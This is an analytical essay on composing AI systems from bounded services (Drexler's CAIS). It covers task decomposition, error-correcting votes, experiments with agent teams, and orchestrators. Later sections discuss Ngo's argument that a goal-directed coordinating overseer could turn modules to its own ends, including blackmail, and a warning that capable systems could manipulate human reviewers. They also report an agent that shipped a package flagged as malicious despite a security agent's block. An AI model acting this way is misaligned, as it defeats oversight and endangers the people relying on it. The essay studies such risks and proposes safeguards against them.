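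This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks every intelligent act requires analogy. It is less relevant to general intelligence, because a neurologist who misjudges a heart case could have trained as a cardiologist. The experiments show that people end up with narrow skills, but the process of acquiring them is not narrow. Kilov describes an archipelago of many such skills but nothing that produces new ones.

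He discusses a theory that creative people produce many ideas without knowing which are good, then keep the few that work. In support, he cites a finding that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their publications. A composed system could use some components to generate candidates and others to select among them. The selectors would still need to recognize a good answer to an unfamiliar problem.

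Most participants in the tumour experiment could use the fortress story once someone pointed it out, so much of the difficulty lay in noticing that it was relevant. In a system composed using Drexler's map, the matching step has to identify such connections. An embedding that sorted problems by subject would put the tumour among medical tasks and the fortress among military ones, and the search would miss the connection. To make it findable, the embedding would have to represent the structure the two problems share. The compression that Krakauer and colleagues ask for may therefore be necessary in the map, even if no single service has it.

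### Measuring the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, taking into account how much those skills differ from what it already knows. Skill is only a product of this process. Under this definition, a program that an engineer writes to solve one kind of puzzle shows the engineer's intelligence rather than its own.

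Chollet warns that developers can make a program skilled at a task by giving it enough data. He imagines a program that stores past situations with the right action for each, then handles any new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game, but however much data it had, it could only handle situations close to those it had stored. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, yet could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably.

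The first three steps of Drexler's procedure have the same structure as Chollet's lookup program, with services in place of actions, so by Chollet's standard they contribute almost nothing to intelligence. The later steps matter far more, but only if the system carries them out itself. Chollet points out that whether a system counts as intelligent can depend on whether its developer is considered part of it. If human engineers build every missing service, the collection is a set of skills and the engineers supply the intelligence. Automated services that do this building should be counted as part of the system. A fair test would give the whole collection a task nobody had prepared for, forbid human help, and measure how much data and computation it used to produce a working service.

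The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the everyday notion reduces to it. A composed system might learn inefficiently and still learn every task. It would score low on Chollet's measure, but an employer might not mind the inefficiency.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that even humans are not general. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, plays chess much worse than an ordinary computer program. The paper recommends specialized AI, which seems to favour Drexler, but it would judge that AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. It objects that a definition based on performance would require an ever-growing list of tests. Judged by speed of adaptation, a large catalogue of components would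 do badly if new ones were slow to build.

They also argue that a system with finite energy cannot do well at infinitely many tasks, because each task would get almost no energy. This rules out mastering every computable task. People do a much smaller set of tasks, many of which require the same knowledge, so one system need not learn each from scratch.

The lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi takes a more demanding view. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 constraints on general intelligence, in eight groups. Bakshi holds that none of them reduces to another, so progress on one does not count as progress on the rest. One constraint is symbol grounding, the requirement that a system's symbols connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols. On this view, a system could pass many tests and still lack something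 essential.

Bakshi keeps a constraint only if lacking it would stop a system from acquiring competence in some substantial class of domains. A system that lacks a genuine constraint should therefore eventually face tasks it cannot do or learn, which gives the builder another test. If the constraints are independent, one breakthrough is less likely to produce general intelligence. Their independence is not evidence against a system whose different parts meet different requirements, although some requirements may apply only to the whole. The list is provisional, as Bakshi examines six constraints in depth, leaves the other seventeen as candidates, and expects some to prove reducible.

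### The premise that AI is narrow

Drexler's starting point in 2019 was that AI systems were "notoriously narrow". Different networks recognized faces, translated sentences and played Go, so composition seemed the natural way to get broad abilities. He wrote that generality was a challenge and not a default, and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalize across all human knowledge. Large language models have since made the premise of narrowness outdated, along with Chollet's judgement, also from 2019, that even the most advanced AI lacked flexibility across a broad range of tasks.

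A single general model now covers much of the range of tasks. For many tasks that no component would once have covered, step 4 now means giving a general model a new role, often without further training.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay, illustrates the change with invented costs. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Once the model exists, services for many tasks can arrive at almost the same time.

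The essay still predicts some specialization, because small models cost less to run. A translation service needs far less computation than a system that does a chief executive's job. The essay also predicts that a few firms will dominate, since few can afford to train the leading models. This need not conflict with Drexler's account, as a commenter on the essay recalled him saying that he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

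General models may also be the missing builder. A system trained on a vast range of text can take on a new role quickly because it already has most of the necessary knowledge. This makes Drexler's procedure much more believable than it was in 2019, but the generality comes from one broad system that developers then restrict to particular jobs. The success of such services is therefore poor evidence that narrow abilities can add up to general ones.

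If developers adapt most services from a few base models, as the essay expects, the services may be less able to make up for one another's weaknesses. A fault in one base model may spread to services throughout the economy. For example, a new service and the service that tests it at step 4 might both be adapted from the same model and share a blind spot.

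## Splitting hard tasks into bounded parts

Some jobs are too large for any single component, even when a system matches requests to services well. The system then needs task decomposition, which means splitting the job into subtasks for separate components and combining the results. Which component does the splitting matters for safety, but the first question is which jobs can be split at all.

### What a split requires

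A job splits well when it meets three conditions. First, whoever divides it can specify each subtask, including what counts as finishing it. Second, each result can be checked before other components rely on it. Third, the subtasks share little context, so each component can learn all it needs to know about the others' work from what they pass to it.

The pump controller comes close to meeting all three. The pressure limit is a number, a theorem prover can check the program against it, and the code writer needs a page of values from the manual, not the translator's knowledge of Japanese. The mix-up over units that burst the pump was a failure of shared context, because the manual gave the unit but the specification that reached the code writer left it out.

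Drexler's most detailed example of splitting a task is engineering design. One component talks with the client, using words, sketches and references to earlier designs, and produces an informal description of what the client wants. Another turns the description into a technical specification, revising the objectives and constraints as it goes. The core components propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specification. The system stores useful designs in a library, and experience with finished products informs later designs.

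Drexler points out that human engineers organize design in much the same way. He argues that the diagram is no more complex than a single agent that has learned engineering, since the agent would have to do the same work internally. "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away," he writes. He expects real systems to split the work more finely than the diagram does, because methods for designing circuits differ from methods for aircraft structures or organic synthesis. He also divides biomedical research into tasks such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems and allocating money.

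The proposing and scoring loop is the easiest part of this example to isolate. A simulator can calculate the stress on a wing without any information about the aircraft's purpose. Writing the specification is harder to isolate. A client who asks for a quiet pump may be worried about patients sleeping next door, and a specification that only limits the average decibel level would allow a pump that clanks every few minutes. Human engineers often catch such mistakes because they understand more than their own tasks require.

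Ngo's counterexample in *Comments on CAIS* is the essay he was writing. For most of the work, he had to keep in mind a holistic impression of Drexler's ideas. He had formed it through conversations and reading, it drew on wide background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share the task of understanding a high-level idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

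Ngo accepts that a general intelligence might be modular, but he objects to requiring people to specify, or even understand, the modules and their interfaces. He expects systems built under that requirement to lose to ones that learn their own internal divisions, because people are not smart enough to know which divisions work best. He noted that even on the relatively simple tasks of 2019, networks trained on a whole task from input to output were beating other approaches.

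Language models have since made the essay seem less difficult. A single model can read Drexler's entire report and write a critique of it, which avoids splitting the task. Alternatively, one model can write notes on the report for another to use. This does split the task, and its success depends on how much of the first model's understanding is missing from the notes. That loss can be measured, at least on simpler tasks.

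### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that small, isolated steps can add up to hard reasoning, even if each person or machine sees only a fragment of the problem. The non-profit Ought began studying this in about 2018, before language models could do much of the work. Its human participants worked on pieces of a problem with little knowledge of the rest. The experiments did not settle whether the approach works for hard, open questions.

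Iterated amplification, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed, turns the same hypothesis into a training method. A person answers a hard question by asking copies of a model easier subquestions. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved model and harder questions. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried it on algorithmic problems such as finding the shortest path through a network, using a simple program instead of a person to generate the subquestions. The model learned to solve the problems, but the researchers already knew how to split them into subquestions.

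Ngo thinks his essay probably also counts against iterated amplification, but less strongly. The method allows many layers of splitting that nobody understands, as long as people can do the smallest pieces. Drexler's proposal allows less of this because each of its services must have a known task.

### How errors accumulate

Even a perfect split creates a problem of reliability. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each component gets its step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is

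0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The system can improve this by having three components attempt each step independently and taking the majority answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When a single attempt is right with probability p = 0.99, a majority of three is right with probability of about 0.9997, and 100 such steps all succeed about 97% of the time. This takes three times as many attempts. With three attempts per step, the chance of success falls to 74% for 1,000 steps and 5% for 10,000, so longer jobs need more votes per step. Voting also lowers accuracy if a single attempt is usually wrong. At p = 0.4, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

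The calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, but copies of one model may not. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses a simple model of shared failure. With probability ρ, all the attempts at a step have the same outcome, and otherwise they are independent. If a single attempt fails with probability ε, voting cannot reduce a step's failure rate below ρε. With ε at 1% and ρ at 0.1, the 100-step job succeeds 88% of the time with three votes, and adding more votes can raise that only to about 90%.

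Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers agree. Correct readings of a pump's maximum pressure are identical, so the system can count them as votes for the same answer, but it can't do this with opening paragraphs for Ngo's essay, because two good ones would differ. Another component could choose the best candidate, but its mistakes would then limit the system's reliability. If it picks a good answer 99% of the time when there is one, a task of 100 such steps succeeds at most 37% of the time, however many candidates it sees.

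### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates splitting and voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models asked to produce the whole sequence usually managed five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

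Meyerson and colleagues had each agent make a single move. The agent's prompt contained a general strategy for the puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The agent returned the next move and the resulting positions, which the system passed to the next agent. The models had no tools, so they could not write a program to solve the puzzle.

For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, then the chance of completing s steps without an error is

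[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

At 99% accuracy per vote, requiring a lead of three votes would solve the 20-disk puzzle only 34% of the time, whereas a lead of four would solve it 99% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long jobs remain affordable. The method depends on small subtasks, because votes count together only if they match exactly. If each agent had to produce 100 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of the sequences would be entirely correct, and the wrong ones would differ from one another. The expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

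The researchers first measured several models' error rates on samples of moves. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a relatively small model without extended reasoning, and calculated that a lead of three would be enough for it. In two runs on the same 10,000 random moves, it got no move wrong in both runs. The system also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

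The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The first few votes settled most moves, though one took 18 rounds. Some moves were harder than others for no apparent reason, and the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict. Discarding suspicious answers improved average accuracy slightly, but it helped more by reducing these shared errors.

The result shows that unreliable components can carry out a very long procedure reliably, but the puzzle suited this approach unusually well. The researchers had defined the steps and supplied the strategy, each move had one right answer, and the disk positions contained all the information the next agent needed. Anchan and Sen calculate that a million-step chain can tolerate a loss of only about one in a million at each handoff, however good the voting is. Passing on a summary of a legal dispute or an unfinished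 experiment would lose far more.

Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution rather than insight, which they define as coming up with ideas, plans and strategies. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, some agents proposed ways to split the problem and others voted on the proposals. They describe the results as promising, but people already know good ways to split up multiplication and can check the answer.

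### Teams of agents on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader experiment on jobs that look more like ordinary work. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A 2026 revision brought the study to 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark.

In the simplest team, three agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator divided the work among three agents and checked what they returned. In a decentralized team, the agents debated for three rounds, and a hybrid team combined an orchestrator with discussion between agents. The researchers gave every setup the same tools, prompts and total compute, so each agent in a team had less compute than an agent working alone.

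The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, and the relative change with the best and worst team designs.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
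| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis gained the most because agents could work on its parts at the same time. One agent read regulatory news, another searched company filings, a third assessed the effects on operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. These centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

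In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe was quick and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work. The team used much of its budget on messages.

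Teams that checked their work through an orchestrator or a debate also made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where the answers were structured numbers. Agents that worked separately made slightly more errors than a single agent. But discussion takes many turns, and by the researchers' fitted formula, doubling a team from three agents to six nearly triples the number. The best team size depends on the task and on what is measured. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, though this doesn't measure the quality of their software.

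Kim and colleagues conclude that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the regression term for this effect was only suggestive after they corrected for testing many terms at once. The result that passed their strictest test was that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents. PlanCraft is both sequential and above the 45% line, so either property could explain why teams do worse on it. The two software benchmarks used only 20 problems each, so any single score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

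The experiment is also an imperfect test of Drexler's proposal, because most of the teams were made up entirely of copies of the same general model, assigned different roles. The study shows when dividing the work helps, but not whether narrow specialists could do the parts.

### When a fresh start is worth the handoff

Splitting a job can keep each component's context short, a benefit that the comparison of teams does not isolate. A single agent accumulates material as it works, and many models make more mistakes as their context grows. A component that starts afresh avoids this but has to rely on a summary of the earlier work. Anchan and Sen weigh these two drawbacks against each other.

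They measure each cost as a loss, the negative logarithm of the chance of success, so that losses from successive steps add up. Let each step add k tokens to the context, and let each token raise the loss per step by λ. A summary has s tokens, and each handoff adds a loss h for the information it leaves out. Handing over after every step beats a single agent when the number of steps L satisfies

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

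Their example is an agent reconciling a ledger, with 400 tokens per transaction, 300-token summaries, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. The right-hand side is 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of fresh agents does better on longer ones. The chain does better still if each agent handles four or five transactions before handing over, because it then needs fewer handoffs. If a model's accuracy did not fall as its context grew, splitting would never be worthwhile.

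Anchan and Sen then tested the theory on computer-generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Some entries reversed a transaction from up to twelve steps earlier and identified it only by number, so the handoff notes had to preserve the right amounts. They measured the context and handoff losses separately and used them to predict that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at a depth of 10 transactions. They then compared the two systems on 100 ledgers at each depth of 20, 50 and 100. The split system won at all three depths, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They did not test ledgers shorter than 10 transactions, where they predicted the single agent would win.

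This makes Ngo's objection more precise. Splitting his essay between writers loses a lot, because a summary of a half-formed impression leaves out much of what the next writer needs. Keeping all the material in one model's context has only a modest downside if the model can use a long report well. Both are reasons to prefer a single agent.

### Results with newer models

Better models could make splitting a task more useful, because they would do each part more reliably, or less useful, because they could handle the whole task at once. Evidence from 2026 supports both possibilities.

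Kim and colleagues repeated the web-browsing test with three newer models. The best team outscored the single agent by 48% to 45% with GPT-5.2, 50% to 36% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and 48% to 34% with Gemini 3.0 Flash, so the strongest single agent gained least. On business software tasks, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared one agent with a pair in which one planned and the other executed. With Claude Opus 4.6, the single agent scored 78.7% and the pair 78.8%, and the single agent cost less. With weaker models, the pair did modestly better. Both agents in the pair had the same tools, so this again tested divided work rather than limited components.

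A capable model gained much more from an expert's plan when the job involved a lot of material. Anchan and Sen describe a 2026 test by Jwalapuram and colleagues that buried investors' transactions in long tables of prices. An expert-designed system, with separate agents to extract and calculate each investor's figures, raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 but GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. Dividing a task doesn't help a component that still fails at its smaller part. Automated systems for organizing agents gained at most 6.6 points on the same job, so much of the benefit came from a person knowing where to divide it.

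Splitting also works well when software can check every part. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested a system that writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, and divides the proof into smaller goals. With GPT-5, giving one copy of this system more computation worked better than running two independent copies, up to about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked through the problem in sequence, this held only up to about 22 calls. The divided system could keep benefiting from extra computation because its parts could build on one another's results.

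Many reported gains from teams of agents shrink or vanish under a fairer comparison. A team makes more model calls than a single agent, and a single model also improves if it answers several times and a vote picks the final answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines that used repeated samples or a matched budget. In one of those studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a simple vote among five answers reached 74.7%.

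In most of these comparisons, every agent had the same question and evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that in this situation messages between agents cannot add information about the answer, although they can help a limited model use the information it has. If the evidence is divided, the agents have new information to share, but they must pass it on and interpret it correctly. When he divided the clues to a four-choice problem among the agents, their debate did worse than random guessing.

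### Which tasks have been shown to split

The strongest evidence for splitting tasks comes from long procedures with known steps, searches that can run in parallel, and programs that can be checked automatically for correctness. In the best cases, the work had obvious divisions or an expert chose how to divide it. Splitting most clearly hurt performance on short planning tasks, where each action depended on the last and a single agent could already see everything relevant. Dividing software repairs among agents also failed to help, though the samples were small.

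The sequential nature of the task does not alone explain these losses. The Towers of Hanoi is as sequential as PlanCraft, yet a million agents solved it. Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle move by move and passed on its complete state. The PlanCraft teams divided a few simple actions by role, then used a fixed budget to coordinate them. A better division might have avoided much of the loss, so the result is evidence against the way those teams split the work, but it does not prove that such planning cannot be split.

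None of these experiments tests open-ended research. Drexler's list of biomedical tasks describes how people divide such work, but each person can notice an odd result and question the plan. In research, the next step often depends on an unexpected result in the last one, and it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking. Small components might still do most of the measurements, calculations and proofs, but nobody has tested whether they could also choose the questions without one component that understands the whole project.

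## The component that coordinates the others

In the experiments where splitting a task worked best, a person had often decided where to divide it. A system that handles unfamiliar tasks has to make that decision itself. The orchestrator is the component that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results.

### One report, four agents

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this work with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to gather the data. B uses a search tool and returns market news and company filings. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, takes the filings and returns figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses C's figures and B's news to analyze trends. A then combines the results into a summary.

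None of the four could analyse a company's finances alone. B supplies documents, C supplies figures and D supplies calculations. A has the less visible job of working out that the report needs filings, that the figures must come before the trends, and that a profit warning in the news may matter more than last year's revenue. If C reads thousands as millions and D doesn't catch the error, A is the last component that can.

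The whole collection's abilities therefore depend partly on the orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general intelligence could appear suddenly in a network of agents if someone introduced an orchestrator that was better at distributing tasks and choosing tools. The specialists would be the same as before, so no one could foresee the change by testing each one.

### Ngo's argument about the overseer

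Ngo calls the coordinating component an overseer. In *Comments on CAIS*, he argues that it could bring back the danger that designers hoped to avoid by limiting everything else. His argument has four steps:

1. Combining modules so that they perform well on new tasks is difficult and requires a broad understanding of the world.
2. The overseer would probably also need superhuman planning ability and arbitrarily long episodes, because it has to carry out complex plans and monitor them. A translator's episode ends with the text.
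3. For most complex tasks, some combination of modules performs well. If this were false, developers would be using a different approach anyway.
4. An overseer that can find these combinations can get most complex tasks done. If it is goal-directed, it can use the modules to achieve its own goals.

Supporters of composed systems cannot easily reject the third step, because their proposal depends on it. The argument also does not require any module to be dangerous, since B, C and D would work just as well for an orchestrator looking for executives to blackmail.

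The fourth step is conditional, because broad knowledge and long plans don't by themselves give a system a goal that outlasts the job. Ngo accepts that developers can train many services to be bounded and concerned only with the current episode, but he finds this much less clear for an overseer that allocates other services on a large scale.

### Drexler's answer

Drexler argues that a coordinator doesn't need to contain the knowledge of everything it coordinates. Developing and running a chemical-processing system, for example, involves organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations. He argues that managing across these fields has "only limited overlap" with the knowledge and information flows within each one. A manager has to know that the reactor's design depends on the choice of catalyst, but not how the catalyst works.

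He also expects that coordination can be divided, with high-level services delegating to narrower ones. His small-scale example is a mixture-of-experts translation network, whose router he calls a managerial component.

This is a good reply to the claim that the coordinator must be the most knowledgeable component, but a weaker one to Ngo's first two steps. A plant manager may know little about each field but has to know something about all of them, including how a delay in one will affect the others. The managerial component in the translation network only chooses experts for a fragment of text. It doesn't make long plans and is never given a new kind of task.

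Ngo guessed that Drexler would describe the overseer as a set of bounded services, and said the real disagreement would then be about how competitive such a design is. In the financial example, one component might list the information the report needs, another might match each item to an agent, and a third might check the results. This arrangement works less well whenever checking an item requires the reason it was listed.

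Two comparisons would help settle the matter. The first would keep the specialists fixed and vary the coordinator. If the results depended heavily on the coordinator's general ability, that would support Ngo's first step. The second would replace one coordinator that follows a whole job with several that each handle part of it. If performance on long jobs fell sharply, that would support his second step. Several research groups have made the first comparison on short tasks. The second is harder because the jobs that matter most might run for months and have no known plan.

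### Small coordinators with strong workers

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to direct other models, some of them far larger. This model could call a web search, a code interpreter, specialist models for mathematics and programming, and general models including OpenAI's GPT-5. It had up to 50 turns per task, and in each turn it reasoned about the problem, called a tool and read the result.

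The researchers used reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = M · P if the attempt solves the task, and R = 0 otherwise

M is a list of scores for the attempt, including how often it used each tool and how little money and time it spent, all scaled against other attempts at the same task. P lists how much the user cares about each item. A wrong answer earned no reward, and a correct one could earn more if it was cheap and fast.

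They then gave several other models the same tools and coordinating job. The table shows scores on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many disciplines), FRAMES (factual reasoning) and τ²-Bench (using software functions to serve customers). The costs are averages for the first two tests.

| Coordinator | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
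| Trained 8B model | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8 | 74.2 | 75.6 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without the training | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.7 | 52.4 | 55.8 | 19.7 |

General ability was a poor predictor of skill at coordinating. Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers trained to be their orchestrator, coordinated better than GPT-5 even before that training. GPT-5 delegated most of its work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same family. Access to other models lowered GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam, which was 35.1 when it had only search and code tools.

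However, the small coordinators depended heavily on the models they called. Qwen3-8B scored 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam with only search and code tools, and 30.6 when it could call stronger models. It relied mainly on GPT-5. Su and colleagues also tested the trained orchestrator without GPT-5, using a set of models not used in its training. Its score fell from 37.1 to 22.0, though it still outperformed the other coordinators.

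These results suggest that the broad understanding in Ngo's first step has to exist somewhere in the system, but not necessarily in the coordinator. That supports Drexler's position, because designers could give one component the authority to call tools and another the knowledge. The separation holds only if the coordinator sends the stronger model limited queries. If GPT-5 selects each next step and the coordinator simply carries it out, GPT-5 is in effect the coordinator.

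The experiment also shows that developers can train a coordinator on short episodes with a penalty for using resources, at least when they can check the answer within 50 turns. This method would be much harder to use for plans whose results take months to appear.

Later work has continued to use small coordinators. In *COLLATOR* (2026), a trained model with 7 billion parameters writes a specification that assigns work to models with 7, 14 or 32 billion. Size still matters when the training method stays the same. In *E³-Orch* (2026), increasing the coordinator from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the results on every test, for example from 85.4 to 90.4 on a set of mathematics problems and from 15.2 to 20.5 on GAIA, a test that involves research. Both models are small, so these results are weak evidence about how far the gains continue at larger sizes.

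Larger coordinators are not reliably better at every part of the job. *AgentOrch* (2026) compares coordinators that write the whole workflow in advance with ones that choose each step after seeing the last result. The gap in accuracy between the two approaches did not shrink consistently as the models grew. Advance planning would help with safety because a person could inspect the plan before anything ran.

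The coordinator seems to matter more when all the agents are strong general models. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied teams built from models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Replacing the lead agent changed the scores significantly, while replacing the specialists helped about as often as it hurt. But the comparison partly measures writing, since the lead wrote the final document and the scoring favoured longer documents.

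### Faults in the organization

A capable coordinator can still run a badly organized team. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks for building teams of agents, and reports failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work.

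They also changed how teams were organized, to see how much of the problem came from the design and how much from the models, and reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6%. That better organization helps is encouraging for composed systems, because designers can specify roles and checks. But with gains of this size, a system that fails on 60% of its tasks would still fail on about half.

Some faults come from how components communicate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of agents that criticized one another's views until they dropped a correct minority opinion. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. An orchestrator that sees only the final answer would miss both mistakes.

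### Bounded orchestrators

Hyland and colleagues accept much of Ngo's worry. They write that if coordination requires a fully general agent with unrestricted access to information and tools, the design has brought back the single powerful system at a higher level. They list "The orchestrator could become the new monolith" among the objections to their own proposal. They reply that orchestrators must be bounded too, and suggest several ways to do it.

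One is a narrow routing mandate, which limits the jobs an orchestrator can accept and the agents it can call. The orchestrator for the financial report might be able to call B, C and D but not a system that trades shares. A useful mandate also has to limit the sub-agents' permissions, even if the orchestrator itself can take only a few types of action. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. This makes its behaviour easy to record, but by delegating it can bring about anything its sub-agents can do.

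When components have narrow mandates, it is also unclear which component should handle a job that spans several of them, such as buying a company, which involves law, finance and engineering. Hyland and colleagues suggest that some fields may need a nested structure that spreads coordination across several agents or institutions. Ngo and Drexler disagree about whether such a structure can handle a new kind of job without a broad planner at the top.

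Another suggestion is to have independent orchestrators check one another. Two might plan the report separately, and a program could stop the job if one asked for data the other did not need. As with voting, this works only if the orchestrators make different mistakes.

An agent that checks the work must also be able to stop it. In one scenario run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a security agent marked a software package as malicious and sent a message to block it. The agent in charge of the release shipped the package anyway, because nothing in the system forced it to comply. Separating the agent that proposes an action from the one that approves it gives no protection unless ordinary software enforces the approval.

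Hyland and colleagues would also send safety-critical decisions to people or to certified systems, so someone has to define which decisions are safety-critical. A fixed rule, such as requiring a person's approval before the report goes to investors, doesn't depend on the orchestrator's judgement, but it covers only the cases its designers foresaw. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may act so fast that having people check them would make the system uncompetitive. They add that a capable enough system could overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers.

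All these measures are design proposals, and it is unknown how much they would reduce performance. The results with small orchestrators are encouraging because they suggest that a component can coordinate well without broad abilities. But Su and colleagues trained their orchestrator to choose freely among powerful tools, and did not test several orchestrators sharing the job under separate mandates.

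### Coordination without a centre

A network may not need an orchestrator. In the networks and markets that Tomašev and colleagues describe, a client could give the financial report to D, which would find an agent that reads filings, request or buy the figures from it, and do the rest itself. D would coordinate this one job, but no component would hold the plans and permissions for every job. Such a network would not have the single overseer in Ngo's argument, though as a whole it might still behave as if it had goals.

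Removing the orchestrator did little harm to performance in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. On financial analysis, teams that debated without one succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for centralized teams. The debating teams did better on office tasks (66.4% versus 62.1%) and web research (34.7% versus about 32%). However, the teams were small, and all the agents had the same tools and aim.

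The orchestrator's main advantage was containing errors. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures, relative to a single agent, at a factor of 4.4 with an orchestrator, 7.8 in debating teams, and 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results. The differences in finished work were much smaller. Teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents, and the extra-work factors did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other properties of the teams.

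Shekkizhar and colleagues tested a setup closer to a market, in which agents worked for different people or organizations, kept their documents private, and could communicate only by sending messages. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service and contract negotiations.

Agents often failed to look for help, even when they had a directory of the other agents. Whether they contacted anyone depended mainly on whether the task description mentioned that another agent had the missing material. In an antitrust case, the lead agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, but it had never asked the agent in the directory who had the report. Lead agents also routinely submitted their work before replies arrived, and did so more often in larger teams.

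The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, so a false statement could pass through the whole system unchallenged. Buyers' agents also routinely revealed their private spending policies to sellers. In 73 of the 175 valid agreements from contract negotiations, different terms could have made one side better off without making the other worse off.

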